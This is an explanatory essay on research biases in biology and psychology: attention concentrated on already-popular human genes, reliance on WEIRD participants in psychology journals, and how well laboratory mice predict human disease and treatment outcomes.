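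To see which of these properties mattered most, Eswaran and colleagues fitted a regression to 17,353 genes. Other things being equal, a gene with expression one standard deviation above the average had roughly 60% more papers, and a gene whose origin was one standard deviation more recent had about 17% fewer. Being active in fewer tissues made hardly any difference. The regression did not include evolutionary constraint, so it can't show whether constraint predicts attention among equally active genes.

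Gene age fits less well with the idea that scientists simply prefer old, fundamental genes, because a random sample from the rest of the more-studied half was older than the 500 most-studied genes. The comparison probably understates the difference between studied and neglected genes, since the little-studied sample excluded genes with fewer than ten papers. The constraint analysis also excluded genes without a good macaque match.

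Strong expression and conservation are ambiguous because both make a gene easier to study. Eswaran and colleagues lean towards ease as the explanation, and describe the neglected genes as harder to investigate with standard methods. An analyst would need to hold one of the two explanations roughly fixed to separate them.

Pandey, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, picked about 650 genes that were at least eight times as active in the brain as in other tissues, so every gene was abundant there and probably did something for the brain. The most studied 5% still had about 68% of the neuroscience papers, and the least studied half had 1%. The researchers then counted how many other genes rose and fell in activity with each one, which biologists often use as a sign of a central role. This count did not correlate with how much scientists had studied the gene. The neglected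 genes did have somewhat fewer counterparts in other species, and the 100 least studied had fewer than half as many recognisable protein domains (the building blocks that hint at what a protein does) as the 100 best studied. The clearest difference was that scientists had found the well-studied genes earlier. Their median year of entry into the sequence databases was 1988, compared with 2002 for the neglected genes.

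This result suggests that habit matters, but a gene's discovery date is itself partly predictable. Stoeger and colleagues predicted the year of a gene's first paper from the same 430 features with a correlation of 0.48, which rose to 0.71 when they added the history of its homologous genes. The most likely explanation is that biologists using the tools of the 1980s found the abundant, accessible genes first, and attention then stayed on them. Gene families show the same pattern. The first member of a family to get a number, such as AKT1, usually has more papers than the second, such as AKT2, although the two are close relatives. A 2011 study cited by Phan and colleagues found that scientists' favourite kinases, a family of enzymes, had stayed the same for decades with few exceptions. One suggested reason was that people feel more skilled in areas they already know.

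The original obstacles may no longer apply. Of the 27% of genes with less than one full paper's worth of credit, 83% have gene-specific data that an experimenter could start from, and 25% have at least three kinds of such data. This weakens the claim that scientists neglect these genes because they can't be studied, though it doesn't show that each would be rewarding to study.

*The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2022) found that, since the late 1990s, genes first named in a title or abstract within the past five years have received less than their share of papers. This was still true after Stoeger and Amaral accounted for the genes' importance, measured by sensitivity to loss-of-function mutations, visible effects in mice that lack the gene, and GWAS hits. When Covid-19 appeared, scientists quickly began studying the disease but did not change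 which genes they studied. More than half of the human genes relevant to the infection lay outside the usual pattern of research, and scientists left them uncharacterised in the following months.

However, Stoeger and Amaral also found that demonstrated importance can attract scientists quickly. Scientists first highlighted FTO, C9orf72 and PALB2, which have strong links with obesity, dementia and cancer respectively, in the 2000s or later. By 2018, each had been the subject of more papers than at least 94% of protein-coding genes, and only 2.2% of the genes most sensitive to mutations had never been highlighted. But one mention does not mean continued study. Of the 3,943 genes that counted as newly highlighted between 2010 and 2018, 42% did not appear in a title or abstract again in that time, while 40 genes received 21% of the attention.

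The evidence suggests that importance explains part of why some genes are studied more than others, and that how easy they were to study early on explains much of the rest. The size of each effect is harder to estimate because the best predictors of attention reflect both.

### Whether obscure genes harm a career

Stoeger and colleagues raised the concern in 2018 that telling scientists about neglected genes will not change much if they avoid those genes because studying them is bad for their careers. They calculated the median popularity of the genes in papers by scientists who did not yet run a laboratory, then checked who became a principal investigator, the head of a research group. They inferred this from having at least two papers as last author. Scientists whose genes were in the least studied fifth were less likely to become principal investigators, and Northwestern University's announcement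 of the study, *Human Genes: What Makes a Hit* (2018), put the reduction at 50%. Scientists in the middle fifth were about as likely to become principal investigators as those in the most popular fifth, so the career risk seems to lie in studying very obscure genes.

This is also a correlation, and it has an obvious alternative explanation. Little-studied genes mostly appear in large-scale studies, which often have long author lists. A junior scientist whose papers contain many little-studied genes may be a data analyst on a big team, and such analysts may be less likely to start a laboratory whatever genes they work on.

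Richardson and colleagues studied citations, which affect hiring and funding. For papers that named a single gene in the title or abstract, they compared the number of citations with how much scientists had already published on the gene. Papers on less popular genes have typically received more citations in every year since 2001. Mixing different diseases together did not explain the result. Of 602 disease topics, 29 showed a statistically significant relationship, and in 27 of these, papers on less popular genes received more citations. The old worry had some basis, because an earlier study had found around the turn of the millennium that papers on less studied genes had less impact.

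A reviewer suggested another explanation, that popular genes attract many mediocre papers that get few citations. Richardson and colleagues checked and found some support for both explanations. Papers on the least popular genes have sometimes been three to four times as likely to be among the most cited as papers on the most popular genes, and papers on the most popular genes were slightly more likely to be among the least cited. If the difference comes from weak papers on popular genes, a good scientist would have no reason to expect more citations just from switching to an obscure gene.

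For large-scale experiments, Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between citations and the popularity of the genes. The scientists who run these experiments decide which hits to name, and they have little to gain or lose in citations by naming an obscure one.

Stoeger and Amaral found an even larger advantage for papers that highlight a gene for the first time. Since the mid-2000s, these have been about twice as likely as papers on older genes to be among the 5% most cited of their year. Their citations were also no more variable, except in three years around 2000, so the usual view of novelty as a high-stakes gamble did not hold. But the advantage was biggest in GWAS, where about 55% of papers on new genes were among the most cited, compared with about 30% on older genes. Since 2010, papers on new genes have also had much larger teams, mainly because of GWAS. A citation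 to a paper with a very long author list probably helps a junior scientist less than one to a paper with four authors.

The 2018 and 2024 findings can both be right, because citation averages leave out projects that fail and never produce a paper. Brown and Peirson (2018), in *Improving Reproducibility and Candidate Selection in Transcriptomics Using Meta-analysis*, point out that following up a candidate gene can take months or years and that choosing the wrong one can be especially damaging to the person assigned to it.

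Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, worked out how much this could matter, using papers on chemicals instead of genes. They sorted papers by whether they only repeated known relationships between chemicals, reported a new relationship, or introduced a new chemical. On average these got 8.38, 11.00 and 12.90 citations. A scientist's expected citations from a project are the chance $p$ of publishing it multiplied by the average citations for that type of paper. A project on a new relationship is therefore worth as much as a repeat project only if

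$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{repeat}}} = \frac{8.38}{11.00} \approx 0.76$$

A risky project gets more citations on average than a safe one only if it is more than 76% as likely to succeed, or more than 65% as likely if it involves a new chemical. Foster and colleagues think the chances are probably lower than that, and conclude that the extra citations do not compensate for the risk. This is a judgement, because their data contain only projects that led to a paper. Prize-winning scientists did more of the risky work, so it may still appeal to people who care more about a major discovery than about a steady career.

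The timing of rewards may also matter, since a scientist needs enough publications to get hired before an unusual discovery can bring rewards. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) argues that the way universities hire new laboratory heads may select against people who do high-risk, high-reward work. If so, the field could end up cautious even if every paper on an obscure gene were well received, because fewer of the scientists who took the risk would stay to train students. Richardson and colleagues lacked suitable data to include career prospects among the 45 factors they tested. Foster and colleagues suggest adding research proposals to the published record, since proposals also include projects that failed.

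## Western participants: sample audits and experiments across populations

Psychologists rely on Western participants, often their own students. This does no harm if the mental process under study works the same way in people everywhere. Audits of psychology journals show how heavy the reliance is, and experiments in several societies show where it leads to wrong conclusions.

### Auditing the journals

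In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett published an audit of six journals of the American Psychological Association, each the association's main journal for a branch of the subject such as developmental, social or health psychology. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated it for the issues of 2014 to 2018. They went through 3,447 articles and noted the country of each author's institution and the country of each sample, then grouped the countries into regions. (Auditors of animal research record sex in much the same way.)

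The measured American share depends on the coding rules. Under Arnett's rule, an article counts once for each country it sampled, however many studies it ran there, so an article with six American studies and one from elsewhere looks half American. Thalmayer and colleagues kept this rule to compare the two periods, but they also counted every separately recruited sample. This raised the American share from 62% to 67% overall, and from 60% to 74% in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where articles often contain many studies. When an article did not say where its participants lived and all its authors worked in one country, the coders assumed the participants lived there too.

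| Share in the six journals | 2003–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the United States | 68% | 62% |
| Samples from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 14% | 14% |
| Samples from Europe | 13% | 17% |
| Samples from Asia | 3% | 4% |
| First authors at American institutions | 73% | 64% |
| Editorial board members at American institutions | 82% | 82% |

Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each supplied 1% or less of the samples in both periods. A rise in the European share accounts for most of the fall in the American share. Thalmayer and colleagues conclude that the journals now neglect about 89% of the world's population.

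Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009), in *The Weirdest People in the World*, a review that a journal published the following year, introduced the term WEIRD. From Arnett's figures they calculated that an American was 300 times as likely to take part in one of these studies as someone from outside the West:

$$\frac{0.68/0.05}{0.04/0.88} \approx 300$$

In this audit, 68% of the samples come from the United States, which has 5% of the world's population, and 4% come from outside the West, where 88% of people live. Relative to population, the United States has about 300 times as many samples as the non-Western world. The same calculation for 2014 to 2018 gives a ratio of roughly 200. Both ratios are approximate, because the audits count a sample of 30 people as much as one of 3,000.

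Even Western participants are not typical of Western populations. In Arnett's audit, 67% of the American samples in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* consisted entirely of undergraduates. That share had fallen to 39% in 2014–2018, but mainly because psychologists had found another convenient source. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied 43% of the journal's American samples in that period. Its workers are younger, more educated, less religious and more liberal than Americans in general.

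The audits show that study participants are concentrated in Western countries. Convenience is a likely cause, since authors mostly sample the country they work in, and Thalmayer and colleagues mention pressure to produce studies quickly. Wealthy countries dominate other sciences too, but in a comparison of 20 sciences, psychology had the largest share of citations from the United States, at 70%, compared with 37% for chemistry. Chemicals behave the same way in every country, so chemistry would lose little if its research were more concentrated.

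None of this shows that the results are wrong. Psychologists can only find that out by running the same tests in other populations.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two strangers play once, anonymously, for real money. The proposer offers the responder part of a sum. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who also cared only about money and expected this would offer as little as possible.

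In the ultimatum game, proposers in industrialised countries, most of them students, typically offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders often reject offers below about 30%. By the mid-1990s some researchers took such results as evidence of universal, evolved motives. In 2000, Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the game and found that it matched the students' behaviour only if players could learn how their partners had behaved before. They concluded that humans had evolved a sense of fairness suited to a world in which reputation matters.

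Two linked projects then took the ultimatum game and similar experiments to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in Africa, the Amazon, Oceania, Siberia and New Guinea. Henrich and colleagues report the second project's results for 15 societies, including a sample of non-student American adults. In the ultimatum game, the Americans made the second-highest average offer, after the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, the Americans gave the most, nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia gave. In small-scale societies where people deal with each other only face to face, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them, roughly as the evolutionary model had predicted before its builders added reputation.

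The researchers summarised each society's willingness to punish low offers by its income-maximising offer, the offer that earns a proposer the most on average. If the sum is 100 and responders accept only offers of 10 or more, the income-maximising offer is 10, which leaves the proposer 90. If responders accept 10 a fifth of the time, 30 three-fifths of the time and 50 always, these offers earn the proposer an average of 18, 42 and 50, so the best of the three is an even split. The American and Sursurunga income-maximising offers were five times as high as those of 70% of the other societies.

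Offers were higher in societies that participated more in markets and world religions, and punishment was greater in larger communities. The game may therefore measure norms for dealing with money and strangers that people developed as markets and large settlements grew. Henrich and colleagues point out that if the evolutionary modellers had been Tsimane and had only Tsimane data, they would have seen no need to include reputation in their model. The Tsimane are at the opposite end of the range from Americans and about as unrepresentative.

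Comparing students from different countries can also show that a result is local. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter had students in Zurich play a game in which each player could contribute to a group fund, which grew and was then shared equally. Everyone gained if all contributed, but each player did better by contributing nothing. When players could pay to fine one another, cooperation rose steadily instead of collapsing. Many readers took this to be true of people in general. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran comparable games with undergraduates in several industrialised countries. In about half of the samples, many players paid to fine those who had contributed more than they did, which cancelled out the benefit of punishment. Students in the United States, Britain and Australia behaved like those in Zurich.

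A narrow sample can also produce a mistaken theory of development. Psychologists working with American city children had concluded that children under seven understand animals by comparing them with humans. Tests of Yukatek Maya in Mexico and of rural Native American communities in Wisconsin showed none of the three patterns that supported this theory. Humans are the only animal city children know well, so the children may have been reasoning from the animal they knew.

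### The Müller-Lyer illusion

A well-known example of a WEIRD result is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins that spread outwards from its ends, like the tail of an arrow, looks longer than an equal line with ordinary arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world with drawings that varied the lengths of the two lines. They estimated how much longer the arrowhead line had to be before people judged the two equal. The difference was about a fifth for American undergraduates, while the estimate for the San, foragers of the Kalahari desert, could not be distinguished from zero.

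Segall proposed that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and boxes learn to read such fins as corners seen in depth, and so misjudge the lines. Henrich and colleagues used the illusion as a leading example of variation between populations, and reasoned that if vision can vary, it is hard to be sure that any other psychological process doesn't.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the illusion is almost certainly not a by-product of culture. They bring together several kinds of evidence:

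- Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines chose the one that the illusion makes look longer to people. Parakeets, pigeons, horses and capuchin monkeys also respond to the illusion.
- The statistics of natural scenes, without any buildings, are enough to account for it.
- It survives when semicircles or dots replace the fins.
- It works by touch. Blindfolded people who traced raised lines needed a difference of 30% before the two felt equal, compared with 28% by eye. People blind from birth feel it as strongly as sighted people do.
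- Nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, had been blind with cataracts since early infancy. Hours after surgeons restored their sight, all nine saw the illusion in every version shown to them.

Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the study of the Indian children was tiny, used a crude measure and did not establish how much the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone reply that if the children had been guessing, the chance that all nine would give the answer the illusion predicts was 1 in 512, and that the children's doctors found signs of cataracts from birth. Nine children are enough to show that the illusion can arise without a lifetime among carpentered corners. The study can't show whether the illusion is equally strong everywhere, because the children only said which line was longer.

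The case that the illusion's strength varies between societies depends on field data with serious problems. Segall and colleagues worked through interpreters and admitted that they weren't always sure what participants had been told. One tester reported an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers. Segall and colleagues also excluded participants whose answers looked unreliable, including people who always chose the line that the illusion lengthens, and in some groups this removed more than half of the participants. With everyone included, the Zulu would have scored closer to the Western samples.

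The link with carpentry is also weak. Segall's site reports describe mainly rectangular houses in all but two of the non-Western samples, the Zulu and the San. The Bété of Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses and were among the least susceptible, while the Zulu, who lived mostly in round huts, were slightly above average. Sixty years earlier, W. H. R. Rivers had found the strongest illusion among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the jungle in India. When Amir and Firestone reanalysed his figures, these two groups were reliably more susceptible than the Toda, herders in the same country. Amir and Firestone think the cultural account would predict the opposite.

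This does not settle whether culture affects vision. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a reply to Amir and Firestone, compares city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. It reports large differences on several other illusions, including the café wall, in which straight parallel lines appear to slope. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* uses the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. It found that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional Namibian villages saw only circles or saw circles first.

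That difference is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't identify the cause, because villagers and city dwellers differ in much besides their buildings. It is also compatible with Amir and Firestone's conclusion, since it concerns what people notice first in an ambiguous picture, while the Müller-Lyer illusion concerns a misjudged length.

### Many Labs 2 and effects that travel

Henrich and colleagues also list results that change little between societies. People everywhere recognise basic facial expressions at rates well above chance. In a meta-analysis, shared recognition accounted for 58% of the variance and cultural differences for 9%. Two Amazonian societies with very few number words estimate quantities much as other people do. Some abilities appear everywhere but at different ages. Children in every population tested come to understand that other people can hold false beliefs,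 but they first pass the standard test at ages ranging from four to at least nine, and tend to pass earliest in industrialised societies.

Many Labs 2 is the largest challenge to the idea that samples matter. In this project, Richard Klein and colleagues tried to replicate 28 published psychological effects in many countries and reported the results in 2018. About half of the effects replicated. Differences between samples explained little of the variation in results, far less than differences between effects did.

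Measuring this takes some care, because results differ between samples by chance alone. A simple model of the effect measured in sample $j$ is

$$d_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect across all samples, $u_j$ is how far the true effect in that population departs from the average, and $e_j$ is chance error. Only the spread of $u_j$ could reflect culture. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations everywhere and each sample compares two groups of 40 people. The chance error then has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so most samples would give results between about −0.2 and 0.6. A psychologist who compared only the highest and lowest of these could easily mistake the gap for a cultural difference.

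Many Labs 2 weakens a common excuse for failed replications, that the second laboratory had the wrong kind of participants. But part of the uniformity across its samples comes from effects that failed in general, since an effect that appears nowhere can't vary between cultures. The participants were mostly students and internet users, and none of the samples were of foragers or herders like those in the ultimatum game projects. Similar results at universities in many countries don't rule out different results in Tsimane villages.

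An average over 28 effects is also a poor guide to any single one. Sharing money with a stranger may depend on local norms while recognising a frightened face does not. Neither Many Labs 2 nor the WEIRD review drew its effects at random from the field, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of psychology's findings hold across populations. Henrich and colleagues depended on comparisons that others had chosen to make, and researchers have more reason to compare societies where they expect a difference. The only way to find out whether a given effect holds across populations is to test it in different ones. Even the uniformity of a basic process such as vision, which many psychologists would have expected, is disputed.

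### Whether WEIRD is too crude

Dividing humanity into WEIRD people and everyone else puts most of the world in a single category. Psychologists had already argued about this kind of sorting. Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2009) replied to a critic who had accused their 2008 article of lumping the inhabitants of Asia and their close descendants in the United States into one of only two cultural groups.

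The results support the objection, because different studies group populations in different ways. In the ultimatum game, the Sursurunga fall in the same group as the Americans. In the fining game, students within the industrialised world differ from one another. In a survey of how 20 languages describe location, only English, Dutch and Japanese relied mainly on the speaker's own left and right, so the division was not between West and East.

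Henrich and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They compared industrialised with small-scale societies, then Western with other industrialised ones, Americans with other Westerners, and American graduates or students with other adults. They call this sequence a way of presenting the available data and warn against reading it as a single scale. They take no position on whether the differences come from culture, environment or genes. These caveats answer the criticism of their review, but other people can still use the acronym to divide populations into two groups.

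Sample audits can also miss gaps when their categories are too broad. Webster and colleagues extended Thalmayer's analysis to more journals and a longer period and found a slightly quicker move away from American content. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that the extension only distinguished American from non-American content, so it could not show whether the growth in non-American content came from Germany or from Ghana. Even the regional categories hide gaps, since Eastern Europe has 4% of the world's people but supplied only 2% of the European first authors.

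Other psychologists questioned whether representative samples should be a goal at all, and argued that cultural comparison is most useful for testing theories about basic processes. Arnett (2009), in *The neglected 95%, a challenge to psychology's philosophy of science*, answered two supportive and two critical comments on his audit, and traced the dispute to the philosophy of science that dominates American psychology. The critics have a point about design, because testing the carpentry theory requires societies that differ in carpentry but are otherwise as similar as possible, and a proportional sample of humanity would not provide them. But a theorist who has never looked outside the West may not know which differences are worth testing.

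### Multi-country studies and the pace of change

One remedy is for laboratories in many countries to run the same study together. This spreads the cost and lets researchers tell real differences from chance, as Many Labs 2 did. Personality psychologists already have such networks, one of which covers 50 cultures.

Thalmayer and colleagues distinguish studies that export existing tests from studies that begin with local concepts. Exported tests show whether a Western result holds elsewhere, but researchers learn little else about the new place and will miss any effect that nobody in the West thought to look for. This is a streetlight effect in the choice of question, and running a shared protocol in more countries does not remove it. Thalmayer and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. The South African Personality Inventory, which an international team built from scratch, began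 with local concepts.

The need to study non-Western populations is practical as well as theoretical. After the 2004 tsunami, outsiders brought Western models of treatment to Sri Lanka that sometimes did more harm than good.

Changes by journals and societies have had modest results. Arnett had recommended more foreign editors, but the American share of the editorial boards stayed at 82%, and none of the six journals had a board member from Africa or the Middle East in 2018. The Society for Research in Child Development had made unusual efforts, including a conference and special issues on neglected regions, but the mix of authors in its journal *Child Development* in 2018 was indistinguishable from that of the comparable journal in the audit. *Psychological Science*, whose mission is more explicitly international, did somewhat better. Of its first authors, 7% were based in Asia, but almost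 none were based in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East.

Outside the top journals, the number of articles whose records mention Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East doubled between 2003–2007 and 2014–2018. Their share of the literature rose only from 5% to 6%, because psychologists were publishing much more overall. Keyword searches are a rough measure, as a Kenyan author writing about Kenyans may never use the word "Africa". According to The Transmitter's *Psychology research skews mostly white and wealthy*, Henrich thinks the WEIRD paper has so far had little effect on psychology, although researchers have cited it thousands of times.

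## Laboratory mice: comparisons with patients and results in clinical trials

Psychologists can check a result from American students by running the same test in another country, but checking a result from mice in people usually requires a clinical trial, which takes years and can harm participants. Scientists therefore mostly rely on measurements taken in both mice and patients, or on counts of how many animal-tested treatments succeed in trials.

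### How mice became the default

Mice are cheap and uniform, and they breed fast. Their pregnancies last 18.5 to 21 days, according to *Experimental Models and Their Applicability in Inflammation Studies*, which also lists their short lifespan as an advantage because scientists can follow a disease from birth to old age within a few years.

Scientists have used mice to study heredity since the 19th century. *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016) attributes the mouse's present dominance to two later developments. Scientists learned to alter chosen genes in mice in the late 1980s, and later found that almost 99% of mouse genes have an equivalent in humans. Patents and licences limited who could use some of the engineered strains.

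None of this shows that a sick mouse will respond to a drug as a sick person does.

### Two answers from the same inflammation data

By 2013 doctors had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and every one had failed. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* whether the mice used to study such conditions respond like patients. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 people with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial toxin that provokes inflammation. They compared the results with those from mouse versions of the three conditions, each with 16 treated mice and 16 controls.

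They first listed the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in any of the three groups of people. Of about 5,500 such genes, 4,918 had a mouse counterpart that the mouse experiments had measured. For each gene and condition, they took the largest change at any point in time. They then compared the changes in different conditions using R² (the share of the variation in one condition's changes that the other's accounts for) and the percentage of genes that changed in the same direction. If two conditions were unrelated, that percentage would be about 50%.

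| Comparison | R² | Genes changing in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Human injuries and human burns | 0.91 | 97% |
| Human endotoxin and human injuries or burns | 0.47 | 88% |
| Any mouse model and any human condition | 0.00–0.09 | 47–63% |
| Mouse models with one another | 0.00–0.13 | 39–63% |

The patients' responses agreed closely despite differences in age, sex, severity of injury and treatment, but the mice's responses barely agreed with the patients' or with one another.

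Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). They kept only the genes whose expression had changed significantly in both humans and mice. Among these, 77% to 93% changed in the same direction, and the Spearman correlations between the species were 0.43 to 0.68.

An invented example shows how the choice of genes can lead to each answer without any error in calculation. Suppose an illness changes the activity of ten genes in people. In mice, two of them change in the same direction as in people. The other eight don't respond, so their measured changes are random noise, and about half will match the human direction by chance. An analyst who includes all ten genes finds about six matches (60%), which is hardly better than chance. An analyst who keeps only the genes that clearly changed in both species has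 two genes left, and both match (100%).

Some of the gap between the published figures also comes from reporting different measures. The Hospitalist compares the two analyses using the correlation R, which was 0.14 to 0.28 for Seok and colleagues' comparisons with human burns and 0.36 to 0.59 for the reanalysis. Squaring these gives R² values of 0.02 to 0.08 and 0.13 to 0.35. The reanalysis found a much better match, but even its highest value leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

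Each side accused the other of biased analysis. *Pick one* (2014), a post on the stroke researcher Ulrich Dirnagl's blog, quotes Takao and Miyakawa blaming the earlier result on "inappropriately biased methodologies". Ronald Tompkins, one of Seok's co-authors, told Science News (*Debate rages over mouse studies' relevance to humans*) that the reanalysis used "cherry-picked" data. He said the 1,500 or so genes that changed in the same direction made up only about 11% of all the changes in humans.

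The charge of cherry-picking is partly unfair. Keeping only the genes that change in both species does not force them to change in the same direction, and if the responses were unrelated, about half would change in opposite directions. The 77% to 93% agreement is therefore a real finding about the part of the response that the species share, but it gives little indication of how large that part is. A drug developer usually starts with a gene that reacted in a mouse and wants to know whether it will react in patients. Seok and colleagues came closest to testing this when they reversed their procedure, starting from the genes that had changed in mice. The correlations involving mice were still no higher than 0.22.

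Weidner and colleagues applied Takao and Miyakawa's rule to more of the datasets and got a significant correlation in 121 of 137 comparisons. With matches almost everywhere, the rule was no help in choosing between good and bad mouse models. They therefore analysed the data a third way, without cut-offs. They ranked all the measured genes by how much they changed, and tested whether the genes of each known inflammatory pathway (a set of genes that act together) clustered towards the top or bottom of the ranking. They then checked how often a pathway's behaviour in one dataset predicted its behaviour in another.

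By this measure, two human datasets agreed 61% of the time on average, and a human and a mouse dataset agreed 48% of the time. Mouse models differed widely. Mice that had been injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or whose gut had been tied and punctured so that its contents leaked, agreed with the human studies 62% of the time, about as often as the human studies agreed with one another. Data from mice that had swallowed endotoxin showed no correlation with data from patients. These differences can help researchers choose a model, but Weidner and colleagues picked the best models after seeing the results, so the 62% is probably somewhat too high, and only new data could show by how much.

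Some of the mismatch comes from how scientists set up the mouse models. Burns covered a median of 53% of the patients' skin but 25% of the mice's, because mice don't get intensive care and few would survive worse burns. The patients' gene activity also took one to six months or more to return to normal, while the mice's took between a few hours and four days. Other differences are between the species themselves. Seok and colleagues cite a lethal endotoxin dose of 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram for most mouse strains, and a report of shock in people at 30 nanograms per kilogram, which is at least 160,000 times lower.

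This evidence concerns only the use of mice to study acute inflammation. According to Harvard Medical School's *Of Men, Not Mice*, Seok and colleagues noted that their results could not be applied to mouse models for other research. Some readers applied them more widely anyway. For example, *Inflammatory findings on species extrapolations*, a commentary from the same year, states that there is no reason to believe the correlation would be better in any other field. But Seok and colleagues chose inflammation partly because its trials had gone so badly, so it is a poor guide to the average field.

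### Mice that have had infections

Breeders also keep laboratory mice free of most infections so that experiments will be repeatable. As a result, an adult mouse may never have fought off a serious disease, whereas adult humans have fought off many.

In 2016 David Masopust's group at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that the immune systems of adult laboratory mice looked more like those of newborn babies than those of adult people. The mice had few of the experienced T cells (a kind of white blood cell) that collect in human tissues after infections. When the researchers housed laboratory mice with mice from pet shops, the laboratory mice caught infections from them and some died. The survivors' immune systems became more like those of adult humans.

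Three years later Stephan Rosshart, Barbara Rehermann and colleagues at the NIH implanted embryos of a standard laboratory strain into wild mice, so that the pups had laboratory genes but picked up the microbes of wild mice from birth. They then gave these "wildlings" two treatments that had looked promising in ordinary laboratory mice but had failed in people. One was an antibody of a type that had caused life-threatening inflammation in healthy volunteers in London in 2006. Unlike ordinary laboratory mice, the wildlings responded as people had.

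So part of the apparent difference between mice and people comes from how the mice are raised, which scientists can change. The evidence is still thin, since the researchers already knew how both treatments had turned out in people. A stricter test would be to use wildlings to predict the results of trials whose outcomes are not yet known. Wildlings are also harder to keep and vary more than ordinary laboratory mice, and uniformity was one of the main reasons scientists chose laboratory mice.

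### From animal studies to approved treatments

Patients care about whether a treatment works, and gene activity is only a step towards that. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) collected 122 systematic reviews that compared animal and human studies of the same treatments, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. For each treatment, they looked for the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomised controlled trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. They also checked whether regulators had approved the treatment. The percentages below cover the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old.

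| Field | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory diseases, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

The 5% approval rate depends heavily on the mix of diseases. Circulatory diseases account for well over half of the treatments and almost none of the approvals, and without them the rate would be about 10%. Smaller fields have so few treatments that one more approval would change their percentages a lot. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that people may be more likely to review a field where some treatments have already reached patients, which would make the overall rate too high.

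The 5% is a share of all the treatments that scientists had tested in animals, whatever the animal results were. *The 5% Problem* (2026), which surveys how other researchers have used the figure, mistakenly describes it as roughly the share of animal successes that go on to work in people. Some of the other 95% never had a proper trial in people. And for 49 treatments, 31% of those that reached a human study, the first animal experiment came after the first clinical study. Scientists may have run those experiments to explain a human result, in which case the animal work could not have predicted it.

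Ineichen and colleagues report an 86% "concordance" between animal and human results, which they take as a sign that animals predict people better than many critics claim. For each of 62 treatments with at least five animal studies, they divided the share of clinical studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results. The ratios averaged 0.86. This does not mean that 86% of the treatments that worked in animals worked in people, because a treatment with a higher share of positive results in people can offset one with a lower share.

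The ratio for circulatory diseases was 0.88, slightly better than average, yet regulators approved only 1% of treatments in that field. So this agreement is a poor guide to whether a treatment will succeed. The share of studies with positive results also fell as the studies became more demanding, from 79% of animal studies to 62% of clinical studies of all kinds and 50% of randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues relied on how each paper described its results, and authors have reasons to describe their results favourably.

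Other counts are similarly low, though they measure different things. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier attempts, describes one study in which about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials, and another in which animal and human results agreed for three of six treatments. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) found that 20% of 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents had led to clinical trials for the same or a related condition. Among 83 drugs with enough clinical data, regulators had approved only three as new drugs for the condition tested in rodents, and another 29, about a third, for a different condition. The success rate is therefore much higher if approval for any condition counts than if only approval for the original one does.

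### Species differences and weak experiments

A treatment that appears to work in mice but fails in patients may have failed because mice and people differ, or because it never really worked in mice. Scientists need another test system in the first case and better mouse experiments in the second.

Stroke research has a long record of this kind of failure. The drug NXY-059 did well in animals and then failed in trials. One systematic review that Ineichen and colleagues describe followed 37 stroke treatments through 209 animal studies, 75 early clinical trials and 50 late ones. The measured benefit shrank at each stage. The reviewers blamed animal studies that did not assign treatments at random, or in which the people judging the outcome knew which animals had received the drug. They also pointed to small samples and outcomes that differed between animals and patients.

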